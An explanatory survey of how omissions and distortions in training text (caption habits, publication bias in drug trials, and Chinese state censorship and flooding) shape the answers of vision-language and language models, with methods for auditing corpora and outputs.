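The scaling test covered 32 OpenCLIP models of different sizes, trained on 80 million, 400 million or 2 billion image-caption pairs. Errors on ordinary object recognition fell steeply as models and data grew. Errors on position and time did not fall, and errors on negation fell only slightly, to about 87%. Counting improved, but if the trend continued, matching people would take several orders of magnitude more computing power.

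Captions from other languages did not help much either. A small OpenCLIP model whose training data included translated captions scored lower than the English-only version on position (27.4% against 30.6%) and counting (23.3% against 43.4%). It scored higher on negation (15.5% against 11.5%), but still below chance. Kamath and colleagues conclude that speakers of all languages omit this content. One small model is weak evidence for a claim about all languages, and they report no count of the translated captions themselves.

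A larger corpus of the same kind has the same share of each type of content, as the selection formula predicts, but more examples of each. Even 0.1% of two billion captions is two million captions about position, so a low share does not by itself prevent a model from learning. A model can learn colour from a low share of captions because a black shoe and a black horse have the same colour, so each example helps with the other. Scenes described as "before a game" and "before an exam", however, look nothing alike.

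The results from the 32 models are good evidence that this kind of model does not learn about position, negation or time from more web captions, at least over the range tested. They are weaker evidence that scale can't fix the problem in general. LLaVA-1.5 rose from 37.6% to 61.7% on position when it grew from 7 to 13 billion parameters, although it did not improve on negation. Qwen2-VL, with only 7 billion parameters, scored 98.3% on position. Kamath and colleagues accept that the trends might not hold at much larger scales.

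### How newer models do

The study's closed models date from 2024 and did much better on everything except negation. GPT-4o scored 91.5% on position and 95.0% on time but 22.2% on negation. OpenAI's o1 had the best negation score, 64.7%.

Models have since almost solved the position test. *Lost in Space?* (Deng, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 99.5% for GPT-5 and 99.4% for Qwen3-VL-32B on the benchmark the test came from. GPT-4o got only 72.8% in their version, so scores from the two studies aren't directly comparable. Models still do worse on harder spatial questions. When asked how a camera had moved between two photographs, GPT-5 scored 0.66, compared with 0.91 for people and 0.5 for guessing. Left and right also remain relatively hard. In *SpatialChain* (2026), Claude 4.6 correctly answered 76% of "left of" questions and 83% of "right of" questions, compared with 93% for "in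 front of".

A model may also answer a question about position correctly by relying on what is usual. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) cites earlier work which found that models largely do this for some questions about above and below, although they do use the image in simple tabletop scenes. Flipping the picture can test for this, since a model that relies on what is usual will tend to give the same answer for both versions.

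Counting has improved less evenly. In *Counting Circuits* (2026), LLaVA-1.5 7B scored 42.2% on a similar counting test and Qwen3-VL 8B scored 88.0%, so the improvement did not depend on a much larger model. In *Give the Model a Finger*, Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested models on photographs of two to ten objects. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 92.2%, Claude Sonnet 5 74.4% and Grok 4.5 58.9%. With 8 to 80 objects, the best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 52% when asked directly for a number. It had counted up to 60 dots on a plain background without a mistake, so large numbers alone were not the problem. In *Blind-Spots-Bench*, Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) found no model above 60% on counting in images, but their questions were ones that leading models had failed in October 2025.

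Negation is still the clearest weakness. In *Benchmarking MLLMs via Cognitive Expected Scene Graph for Safety-Critical Visual Negation Understanding*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models describe what was missing from hazardous scenes, such as the guard on an angle grinder. Claude Opus 4.8 named 45.4% of the missing objects on the reference list and GPT-5.4 named 34.7%. Most of what they named was correct (78.4% and 75.3%, respectively). GPT-4o drafted the list and people reviewed it, so it may be incomplete.

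The same study shows that scoring such captions automatically can mislead. The researchers deleted the negation words from the reference captions, turning "no fire extinguisher" into "fire extinguisher". Most of the usual measures, which compare wording or listed objects, scored these reversed captions higher than any model's answers.

### Asking writers for the missing content

A low count does not show why writers left something out. They might have found it hard to put into words, or the pictures might have contained little of it. To test this, Kamath and colleagues paid writers to caption the same 100 images under four sets of instructions. Three sets came from the existing datasets COCO, LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo, the last of which was used to train Molmo. The researchers wrote the fourth, which asked for all four kinds of content. Captions had to be at least eight words long, with no maximum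 length. The table shows how many of the 100 captions contained each kind of content.

| Content | COCO instructions | LLaVA-1.5 instructions | PixMo instructions | Kamath and colleagues' instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| Number | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| Negation | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Time | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

The images were identical, so the differences come from what the writers thought they should say. This is the study's best evidence that the gap comes from people leaving things unsaid. The rise in language about time from 2% to 44% is harder to interpret, because COCO's instructions told writers not to describe what might have happened in the past or future. But the LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo instructions, which did not ask for language about time, also produced hardly any.

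Requiring longer captions was less effective than asking for specific information. When writers had to produce at least 50 words under the COCO instructions, 10 of 50 captions mentioned position and 25 gave a number, but none included negation or time. The content of the images also limited what writers could report. Most of the numbers were twos, partly because few images showed more than two of anything.

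A small experiment tested whether training on more counting examples would improve a model's counting. The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 13B on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, to match the share that their instructions had produced. Its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. A control model, fine-tuned on the same number of examples but with only 6.9% counting, reached 50.7%. The 3.7-point difference amounts to about 19 of the 507 test images, so chance could account for some of it. Because the extra examples came from an existing set of counting questions, the experiment tests only the share of counting data. Nobody has yet trained a model on a large set of captions written to the new instructions.

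### Captions written by a model

Developers increasingly have models write training captions, which is cheaper than paying people. GPT-4 wrote much of the data for LLaVA-1.5, with instructions to cover object counts and relative positions. Number keywords appeared in 12.4% of the training data, but the estimated true rate was 6.0%. In COCO, where people wrote the captions, the rates were 10.8% and 10.4%. Some of the false matches may come from other parts of the LLaVA-1.5 mixture, but many were GPT-4's mistakes, such as writing "left of" for something on the right.

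GPT-4's captions had the same gap for two reasons. GPT-4 had learned mainly from human writing, so it also tended to leave out negation and time unless specifically asked for them. When asked for positions and numbers, it often got them wrong, because it was poor at the skills the captions were meant to teach. An auditor who counted only keywords would have taken those wrong answers as evidence that the gap had been fixed.

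Model-written captions can fill a gap if the request is specific and the results are checked against the image. Park and colleagues used a language model to suggest objects that might be in a scene, based on its caption. A second model checked the image to confirm that they were absent, and the first then added this to the caption. Together with captions based on questions whose answer was "no", this produced 229,000 examples. Training on them raised several CLIP models from 65–71% to 79–81% on a test of whether an object is present. On a harder test with more varied negation, the scores rose only from 57–59% to 63–64%. Training on plausible missing objects usually helped more than training on random ones. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) describes the same approach with about 30 million captions. The image-checking model can make mistakes, so people still need to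 read a sample of the captions.

### Searching ordinary text

The same steps work for text without pictures, but the auditor has to get the missing fact from another source. Search tools make the counting quick. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes an index of 5 trillion tokens that uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. Sorting puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so the program can count them by finding the first and the last, usually within a fraction of a second. It can also retrieve the documents and search for combinations of phrases. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compressed the index to 44% of the size of the text and made about 46 terabytes searchable online, including three recent crawls of the web.

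*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) takes an answer from one of the Allen Institute's OLMo models, finds long, distinctive passages that appear word for word in the models' training data, and shows the documents that contain them. The tool is little help with an omission, since the missing fact has no words in the answer to trace. It can find training documents that contain the wording the model used instead, but a match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer.

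Exact searches miss rewordings. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in a program broke up OLMoTrace's matches, so the true source of longer passages often no longer ranked first. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool that also accepts similar words and small insertions or deletions, and searches 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds. But similar words can state different facts. For example, SoftMatcha 2 gives "gold medal" and "bronze medals" a similarity of 0.62.

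An auditor should therefore search for several wordings of the fact, read a random sample of the matches and correct the count as Kamath and colleagues did. A count of zero shows only that those wordings are absent. The auditor should also check separately for copies of the same page, because a thousand matches may all come from one press release, and compare the count with a suitable baseline, such as the count for a similar fact that the model does mention.

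All of this requires access to the corpus. The developers of GPT, Claude and Gemini do not publish theirs, and a search of the open web can't show which pages they filtered out, what they licensed from publishers or what their own models wrote. If a fact is rare in every open corpus, it is reasonable to guess that it is rare in the closed ones too, but only the developers can check. For the same reason, outsiders can't tell whether closed models improved on position because of their size, their training methods or data collected to fill the gap.

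## Publication bias: checking answers against trial registries

Regulators hold records of drug trials that journals never published. Without access to a model's training corpus, an outside auditor can compare these records with the medical literature to find what the literature lacks. The auditor can then check whether the model's answer resembles the literature or the full record.

### The file drawer

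Publication bias is the tendency to publish studies more often when their results are positive or statistically significant (unlikely to arise by chance alone). In 1979, the psychologist Robert Rosenthal called it the file drawer problem, because the other studies stay in researchers' file drawers. The American Medical Association (2009) describes his worst case, in which journals are filled with the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance, while the 95% that found nothing go unpublished.

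Many of the missing studies are never submitted to a journal. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites research on experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation. The researchers who ran them never wrote up about two-thirds of the null results. Lee also cites a comparison of ordinary psychology papers with Registered Reports, a format that guarantees publication whatever the result. Of the 152 ordinary papers, 96% reported a positive result, compared with 44% of the 71 Registered Reports. Some of that difference may be because researchers choose Registered Reports for riskier ideas.

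Antidepressant trials allow a more exact measurement of publication bias. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared journal articles with reviews by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in a marketing application, fix its methods of analysis in advance, and submit the raw data, so it can't decide afterwards which results the agency sees. The reviews covered 74 trials of 12 drugs, with 12,564 patients.

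| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

By the FDA's judgement, 51% of the trials were positive. In the journals, 48 of 51 were, or 94%.

The 11 trials in the second row that appeared as positive are a different problem from the 22 that did not appear, because their articles presented another, favourable result as if it were the main one. Nine of the articles omitted the result the company had originally named as the main outcome, and two gave it less prominence. Someone who counted articles in a training corpus would count all 11 as evidence that the drugs work.

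The journals also made the drugs look stronger. Turner and colleagues measured each drug's advantage over placebo in standard deviations, a unit based on how much patients' scores vary. The average advantage was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals. It was 0.37 in the FDA's data for the published trials alone. The unpublished trials therefore account for about 0.06 of the 0.10 difference, and the other 0.04 comes from how articles reported their results. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the unpublished trials or journals had rejected them.

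The published literature may show no sign of the gap. A common check is to plot each trial's effect against its precision, since a lack of small, unsuccessful trials should make the plot lopsided. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* describes such plots for the same 12 drugs. None looked lopsided, although the results of 60% of the sertraline trials and 67% of the bupropion trials were unpublished.

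Reporting has improved since then. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) examined 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately presented all 15 positive trials but only 7 of the 15 negative ones. The average effect size was 0.24 in the FDA's data and 0.29 in the journals.

### How selection inflates an effect

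Publication bias can double the apparent size of an effect even if every researcher reports honestly. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) illustrates this with a journal that publishes every significant result and one in ten of the others. A result counts as significant if the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The standard error measures how much estimates of the same thing typically vary by chance.

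Suppose the true effect is one standard error and 1,000 teams each measure it once. Their estimates form a bell curve around 1. About 170 estimates are significant and average 2.45. The other 830 average 0.70, and the journal publishes 83 of them.

average published estimate = (170 × 2.45 + 83 × 0.70) ÷ (170 + 83) = 475 ÷ 253 ≈ 1.9

Readers therefore see an effect almost twice as large as the real one. Two-thirds of the published studies are significant, compared with only 17% of all the studies that teams carried out. A model that reports the typical published finding instead of the average would exaggerate further, because the typical published study is one of the 170 significant ones.

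Publication bias inflates strong effects much less. If the true effect is three standard errors, most studies are significant anyway, and the published average is about 3.2 standard errors. If there is no effect, positive and negative errors cancel out in the average, but about a third of the published studies still report a significant effect.

As in the general selection formula, only the ratio between the publication rates of significant and non-significant results matters. Andrews and Kasy show that repeating published experiments can reveal this ratio. Without selection, a significant result followed by a non-significant repeat should be as common as the reverse. If the first pattern is ten times as common, journals are ten times as likely to publish a significant result as a non-significant one.

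Andrews and Kasy estimated a ratio of more than 30 from replication projects in experimental economics and psychology. In the example above, a ratio of 30 would raise the published average to 2.2. For studies of the minimum wage, they found that significant evidence of job losses was about three times as likely to be published as a non-significant result. No single correction would therefore suit every field. A larger replication project tested findings from 164 social science studies. According to Aarhus University's *Replicability under the microscope*, about half held up, often with weaker effects than in the original studies.

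### Comparing an answer with both records

Auditing a model for publication bias requires two lists of trials for the same drug, one from journals and one from the regulator. Vilazodone, an antidepressant approved in 2011, is a good test case. The FDA's reviews cover seven trials. The two positive trials, which enrolled 877 patients, were published in journals, but Turner and colleagues found no publication for any of the five negative trials, which enrolled 2,050. A model could accurately answer that two placebo-controlled trials found the drug effective, yet omit the five negative trials.

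Turner and colleagues give no registry number for any of the five missing trials, so a search of ClinicalTrials.gov, the main US registry, could easily miss them. The auditor therefore has to read the FDA's reviews. Most of the missing trials tested doses other than the 40 mg used in the published trials, so a good answer may give them less weight, but it should still mention them.

The auditor first asks an open question, such as what the placebo-controlled trials of vilazodone for depression found. The auditor then asks, in separate conversations, how many trials the company ran before approval and how many the FDA judged positive. Web search should be off at first, since otherwise the test measures what the search tool finds.

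A simple scale shows where a numerical answer lies between the two records:

position = (model's figure − regulator's figure) ÷ (journals' figure − regulator's figure)

A score of 0 means the model's estimate matches the regulator's figure, and 1 means it matches the journals'. If a model estimates that 80% of the trials of the 12 older drugs were positive, its score is (80 − 51) ÷ (94 − 51), or 0.67. Effect sizes are less useful here because the regulator's 0.31 and the journals' 0.41 are so close that a small error in the model's estimate changes the score a great deal. For the newer drugs, the regulator's and journals' figures differ by only 0.05.

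A position near 1 does not prove that publication bias caused the answer, because the model might tend to give favourable answers in general. Comparing several drugs can help separate the two explanations. Replacing the journals' data with the FDA's lowers the estimated effect by 10% for fluoxetine and 41% for nefazodone. If publication bias is the cause, the model should overstate nefazodone's effect by more. If it overstates both equally, the cause is probably something else. Lee proposes a similar comparison between medical fields, testing whether models make larger errors where publication bias is worse.

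One weakness of the test is that the correction has now been published too. A model trained on Turner and colleagues' article may repeat the figures of 51% and 94% when asked about antidepressants in general, yet describe only the published trials of a particular drug. Questions about single drugs are therefore more revealing. If the model then lists the missing trials when asked about them directly, the omission does not come from a gap in the corpus.

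The FDA's record also has limits. Turner and colleagues studied only approved drugs, and they compared evidence on whether the drugs work, not on their side effects. An auditor checking whether a model understates harms needs a different list.

### Simulated participants and inflated effects

Much of the evidence on whether models inherit publication bias from the literature comes from studies that use models as the participants in psychology experiments. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) repeated 156 published experiments with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. The simulations reproduced 73–81% of the main effects, depending on the model. When the original study had found no significant effect, the simulation found one in 68–83% of cases. The simulated effects were two to three times as large as the human ones.

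One would expect these results from a model that has learned that experiments usually work, but publication bias doesn't readily explain why the model's effects are two or three times larger than those in journals. Cui and colleagues compared the models with published effects, which selection had probably inflated already, so publication bias would explain only why a model's effects are as large as the published ones.

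A rival explanation is that simulated people vary too little. Li Ning, one of the researchers, argues in Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study* that people's minds wander, whereas repeated calls to one model produce similar answers.

Suppose, for example, that a message raises people's average rating by 0.2 points, with a standard deviation of 1 point and 100 people in each group. The difference is 1.4 standard errors, which is not significant. If simulated groups of the same size show the same 0.2-point rise but a standard deviation of 0.4, the difference becomes 3.5 standard errors, which is highly significant. The standardised effect also rises from 0.2 to 0.5, even though the model has not exaggerated the message's influence. Comparing the raw differences between groups, instead of standardised effects or significance, would avoid the problem.

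Some of the extra effects may even be real, because a small human study can miss an effect that exists.

A second project, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, used a better benchmark of 70 US survey experiments whose researchers had registered their plans in advance. GPT-4 answered as members of the public, and the team calculated predicted effects from its answers. These had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects. The correlation remained strong for studies that had not been published by the model's training cut-off, so memory of the results can't explain the match. But GPT-4's predicted effects were around twice the actual size, as Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out in an article on the version published in *Nature* in 2026.

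This is better support for inherited bias because the set of experiments was not limited to published ones, but the cause is still uncertain. GPT-4 answered survey questions in character and was not asked whether the studies would succeed, so its answers may exaggerate how easily a message sways a reader without reflecting any expectation about experiments.

In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) warn that good agreement between simulated and human answers in one set of experiments cannot rule out systematic errors in the next. They favour collecting some human answers in each new study and using them to correct the simulated ones.

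### Forecasts that are too cautious

Results differ when models are asked directly whether a hypothesis is true. In October 2026, Igoe, Grand and colleagues did this in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* with biological claims, such as that a drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in a certain line of cancer cells. The models saw up to 16 related results and gave a probability that the claim was true.

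Given a true claim and a false one, GPT-5.6 Sol rated the true claim higher about 74% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 did so about 75% of the time. But their probabilities were generally too low, and overall they scored no better than a forecaster who always says 50%. If the models had learned from journals that nearly every experiment succeeds, their probabilities should have been too high.

However, the test did not represent biology fairly, because Igoe and colleagues selected the claims so that exactly half were true, unlike in the databases they drew on. A model that predicted that most drugs have no effect on most genes would have looked too cautious, even if that prediction was sensible. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their probabilities only modestly. The databases also include negative results, which often go unpublished elsewhere. The findings therefore rule out the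 simple idea that models predict everything will work, but a model could still overestimate the benefits of antidepressants while being cautious about the effects of drugs on genes.

Igoe and colleagues corrected this caution in a smaller open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, by rewarding it for giving probabilities close to the outcomes. The training greatly reduced its calibration error, the gap between its stated probabilities and how often the claims were true. When they left one area of biology out of the training, a version of the model still gave probabilities of about the right size there, but its ability to tell true claims from false ones did not carry over. This suggests that a model can become better calibrated in a field without learning new facts about it, but needs such facts to rank the field's hypotheses.

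A study of machine learning seems at first to support the same conclusion. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had five recent models predict how 269 changes to machine-learning programs would affect the programs' scores. They concluded that every model underestimated the effects. For a real change of 1 unit, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted a change of 0.61 on average.

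But a forecaster with incomplete information should make predictions that vary less than the outcomes, so it is more useful to look at the average outcome for a given prediction. Dividing the share of variance explained (0.49) by 0.61 gives about 0.8, so when Opus 5.5 predicted a change of 1 unit, the real change averaged only 0.8. By this measure, its predictions were slightly too large. The study is better evidence that the models did not lean towards expecting success, since their predictions averaged close to zero when a change made no difference.

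Post-training also affects how optimistic a model is. *OptimismBench* (2026) measures whether models give good outcomes higher probabilities than bad ones. Fourteen of 16 models leaned towards optimism, while Anthropic's frontier models leaned towards pessimism. Alignment training, the part of post-training meant to make a model behave as its developers want, reduced the bias in all five comparisons of Qwen models but increased optimism in all four comparisons of Llama models. An optimistic answer about a drug could therefore come from the journals, post-training or both.

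### Predicting registered trials

Clinical trials offer a more direct test, because a registry records a trial's aims before anyone knows the result. Lee proposed such a test in April 2026 but did not carry it out. Lee planned to take 200–500 completed trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, give models only the information available at the start of each trial, and ask for its probability of success. Lee expects models to overestimate that probability for trials that failed.

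That measure is not enough on its own, because any imperfect forecaster gives some failed trials a high probability and some successful ones a low probability. The auditor should compare the average forecast for all the trials with the share that succeeded. If the forecasts average 65% and 45% of the trials succeed, the model overestimates the success rate by 20 percentage points. The trials should also have ended after the model's training cutoff, since otherwise its training data may include the results.

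Yu (2024) ran part of this test in *Can artificial intelligence predict clinical trial outcomes?* and reports that GPT-4o had high recall for early-phase trials, which means it identified most of the successes. A model that predicted success every time would have perfect recall, so this result could reflect strong optimism or good judgement.

A much larger study, *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (November 2026), covers 7,207 registered trials and compares forecasts with a reference that ignores the treatment. Language models achieved a modest skill score of 0.20. They were also overconfident, since the ranges meant to contain the true result 90% of the time did so only 58–70% of the time. This does not show that the models expected too much success, because a result can fall outside a range on either side.

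### Spin in medical abstracts

Published trials can still mislead a model through spin, reporting that makes a treatment sound better than the results justify. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, tested 22 models on 30 abstracts of cancer trials. None of the trials had found a significant benefit on its main outcome, but every abstract overstated the treatment's benefit. Earlier researchers had rewritten each abstract without spin, kept the length similar and replaced the treatments' names with generic labels.

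Spin can involve leaving out results as well as wording them favorably. In one pair of abstracts, the treatment had not significantly delayed the cancer's progression. The original abstract described the treatment as "at least as effective" as the alternative, while the new version described it as "not more effective". The original also left out the death rates, which the new version included: 35.4% with the treatment and 33.5% with the alternative.

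Models and experts rated the treatments' benefit from 0 to 10. The experts' ratings were 0.71 points higher for abstracts with spin, and every model's ratings rose by more than that. This included models that were good at recognising spin, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was right 97% of the time when asked whether an abstract contained it. Yun and colleagues found that prompts could reduce the effect, for example by including a label that stated whether the abstract contained spin. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

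Spin also seemed to remain when the models rewrote the abstracts in plain language. Three models rated the summaries, and on average they rated the treatments' benefit 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the original abstract had spin. The difference depended mainly on which model did the rating. Since spin easily swayed these raters, human readers might have seen a smaller difference.

An auditor can ask a model to state a trial's planned main outcome and its result before judging whether the treatment works. This would not have helped with the nine antidepressant articles that left out the planned result, for which the model would need the regulator's review.

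A model with a search tool may still miss that review. In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) argues that a query built around a hypothesis tends to match articles that support it, and that the bias grows when models write smooth summaries and automated reviewers reward confident claims. Chauhan estimates that AI systems for scientific research could amplify the bias by a factor of 2.18. This estimate multiplies assumed factors of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2 for the three steps, none of which Chauhan measured in a working system. The argument about search is plausible, but the figure is not a sound basis for correcting a model's answers.

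### Training on failed experiments

If missing failures distort what models learn, adding them to the training data should help. Chemistry provides some evidence. Lee describes work by Toniato and colleagues (2025), who found that language models became better at predicting what a reaction would produce when their training included failed reactions. Chemists choose reactions they have some reason to expect will work, so each failure helps show where those expectations are wrong. Lee also cites BaNEL, a method that improved a generative model using only its failed attempts, on tasks where success was very rare.

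Both results concern narrow tasks in which a program or a laboratory can label each attempt a success or a failure. Medical trials are harder to label. Lee distinguishes failures of method, such as a trial with too few patients, from sound experiments that found no effect, and from cases where nobody can tell which it was. A model trained on all three as if they were the same might treat a flawed trial as evidence that the drug does not work.

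Lee has also proposed, but not run, an experiment on this. Models would predict the results of trials after reading about related successes, related failures, both, or both with the cause of each failure explained. Lee expects models that read only about successes to predict less accurately than models that read nothing. If so, a search tool that retrieves only journal articles could make a model's answer about a drug less accurate.

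## State control and self-censorship in the source text

Publication bias can arise unintentionally, but governments often shape the written record on purpose by deleting text, publishing large amounts of their own, and making people reluctant to write. All three methods can make a model omit a fact from its answers, but they leave different traces in the corpus and need different fixes.

### Removal, flooding and silence

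*Censorship Chokepoints* (Zhang and Sastry, 2025) distinguishes measures that destroy information permanently, such as deleting posts and accounts, from measures that draw attention away from it, such as recruiting people to post pro-government comments. It also describes how control leads to self-censorship. Rules that tie accounts to real identities make users afraid of punishment. Platforms may also keep their lists of banned words secret, so users avoid anything that could be considered controversial, and the resulting gap in the text can include material that isn't banned.

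Suppose, with invented figures, that people would freely write 1,000 documents about a protest, and that 200 of them would mention deaths. If censors delete 150 of those 200, the deaths appear in 50 of the remaining 850 documents, or 5.9%. If the state instead adds 2,400 articles that leave out the deaths, they appear in 200 of 3,400 documents, which is also 5.9%. If 150 of the 200 people who would have mentioned the deaths decide to write nothing, the deaths again appear in 50 of 850 documents.

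A model that matched these shares would mention the deaths equally rarely in all three cases. But after flooding, the training text contains 200 accounts of the deaths, four times as many as in either of the other cases, so the model is more likely to have encoded the fact and to produce it when asked directly. After removal, copies may survive abroad, in archives or in other languages, and a developer could add them to the corpus. Self-censorship leaves no copies, so someone would have to interview witnesses or find another record.

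A fact that censors have removed from text in one language may still be common in another. If a model omits such a fact from its Chinese answers, it may have learned the fact from English text but failed to recall it in Chinese.

### Two Chinese encyclopaedias

In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) made an early attempt to trace censorship from text into a model. They compared Chinese Wikipedia, which China blocks, with Baidu Baike, a mainland encyclopaedia with 16 times as many entries. Baidu Baike reviews every edit before publication, requires editors to register their real names, and accepts only government media as sources on sensitive subjects. It had no page on the "June 4th Incident" of 1989 or on the activist Chen Guangcheng, although Chinese Wikipedia covered both. When Yang and Roberts tried to create a page for another activist, Wu'erkaixi, the site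 returned an error.

They studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts are close together. Other researchers had trained one set on each encyclopaedia with the same method. For each word of interest, Yang and Roberts calculated:

score = average similarity to positive words − average similarity to negative words

They then subtracted the Wikipedia score from the Baidu Baike score and divided the result by the standard deviation. A negative figure means Baidu Baike was less favourable. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. They took one set of positive and negative words from themes in Chinese propaganda, such as stability and chaos, and the other from a general dictionary of praise and criticism.

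| Subject | Propaganda words | General words |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Surveillance | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| People the party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 |

Most of the differences are in the expected direction, but the last row is inconsistent. Yang and Roberts expected Baidu Baike to be hostile to dissidents on both measures. They suggest that it contained too little text about these people to give their names a stable meaning. Chinese Wikipedia, though far smaller, had more pages linking to 12 of the 18 people than Baidu Baike did. If Yang and Roberts are right, an auditor who looks only for hostile language could miss that text has been removed, because removal leaves a name with weak associations that aren't necessarily negative.

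Yang and Roberts also used the embeddings in programs that labelled news headlines as positive or negative. The best program was right 82.8% of the time with Baidu Baike's embeddings and 81.6% with Wikipedia's, so accuracy alone would have shown almost no difference. But the two sets of embeddings led to different mistakes. For a headline in which Taiwan's president hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does, one program gave a negative label with Baidu Baike's embeddings and a positive one with Wikipedia's.

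The comparison can't isolate the effect of censorship, because the two encyclopaedias also have different editors and readers. Modern models train on both kinds of text at once, so the effect depends on how much of each is in their training data.

### Official wording in the corpus

In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues measured how much official Chinese text appears in CulturaX, an open corpus built from web crawls. They compared its 189 million Chinese documents with about 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to central government scripts, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They counted a document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with an official article.

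About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64%. Among documents that named political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the search term. For football and the weather, the share was close to the overall rate. By comparison, Chinese Wikipedia pages made up 0.04% of the corpus.

These percentages count documents that contain official wording, whether or not the state wrote them. Most matching documents shared only some passages with the official article. Two assistants read pairs just above the threshold, and one judged that 86% involved copying, while the other judged that 95% did. The two collections cover only part of what the Chinese state writes or edits, so the true share of state-influenced text is probably higher.

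Counting by web address gives a much lower figure. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* that state media websites supplied only 0.2% of the Chinese pages in another open corpus. The two results are compatible, because only 12% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched came from known government or news sites, and 12% of 1.64% is about 0.2%. The corpora and definitions differ, so the close agreement is partly luck. Still, a developer who excluded state outlets by address would probably leave most of the official wording in place, since other sites have copied it.

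Independent publishers can also make the corpus more one-sided by withdrawing from it. Li and colleagues looked at pages from state-funded or state-run media in English web crawls, a category that includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. Outlets under editorial control supplied 39% of these pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. These figures use labels from 2025, when the US government's international broadcasters counted as controlled, but with labels from 2022 the share still rises from 33% to 82%. The last jump, after mid-2024, came mainly from independent outlets opting out of web crawlers. Their pages fell several-fold, while controlled outlets' pages changed far less. State-funded and state-run media made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, so the shift matters most for subjects that few others write about.

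Waight and colleagues could not inspect the training data of commercial models, so they looked for official text in the output. They chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of the official articles, gave each model the first ten words, and checked whether it completed the phrase almost exactly. Several GPT and Claude models did so for between 3% and 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web, so they had probably trained on this wording. But a model can complete a phrase without repeating its claims in an ordinary answer, so the researchers also had to test whether the official text changes what models say about politics.

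### From the corpus to the answer

To test cause and effect, Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B, an open model, on more Chinese text. Its original training data contained very little Chinese. They trained one version on the scripted articles, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled media about similar subjects, and a third on general web text. They then gave all three versions and the original model the same fine-tuning in English so that the models could answer questions. For each of 144 political questions about China, GPT-4o compared each version's answer with the original model's and chose the one more favourable to the Chinese government.

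After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but less so. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model called China a democracy, but after the same amount of general web text, it still called China an autocratic state.

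The experiment tests flooding, because the researchers only added text. The model's new answer about autocracy therefore can't come from a gap in its earlier training text, and the older answer may still be recoverable from its parameters. The effect may not be the same size in commercial models, because Llama 2 had little other Chinese text to balance the articles and was trained on them last, which tends to give text more influence. Waight and colleagues say the experiment shows a plausible mechanism and don't claim that it reproduces commercial training. They did find similar results with the newer Llama 3.1.

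If official Chinese text influences commercial models, their answers should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues tested this with contrastive prompting, putting the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They translated the answers so that readers saw each pair in one language. Nine research assistants, who did not know which answer was which, chose the one from the Chinese question as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions that were not about China, they chose it 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance.

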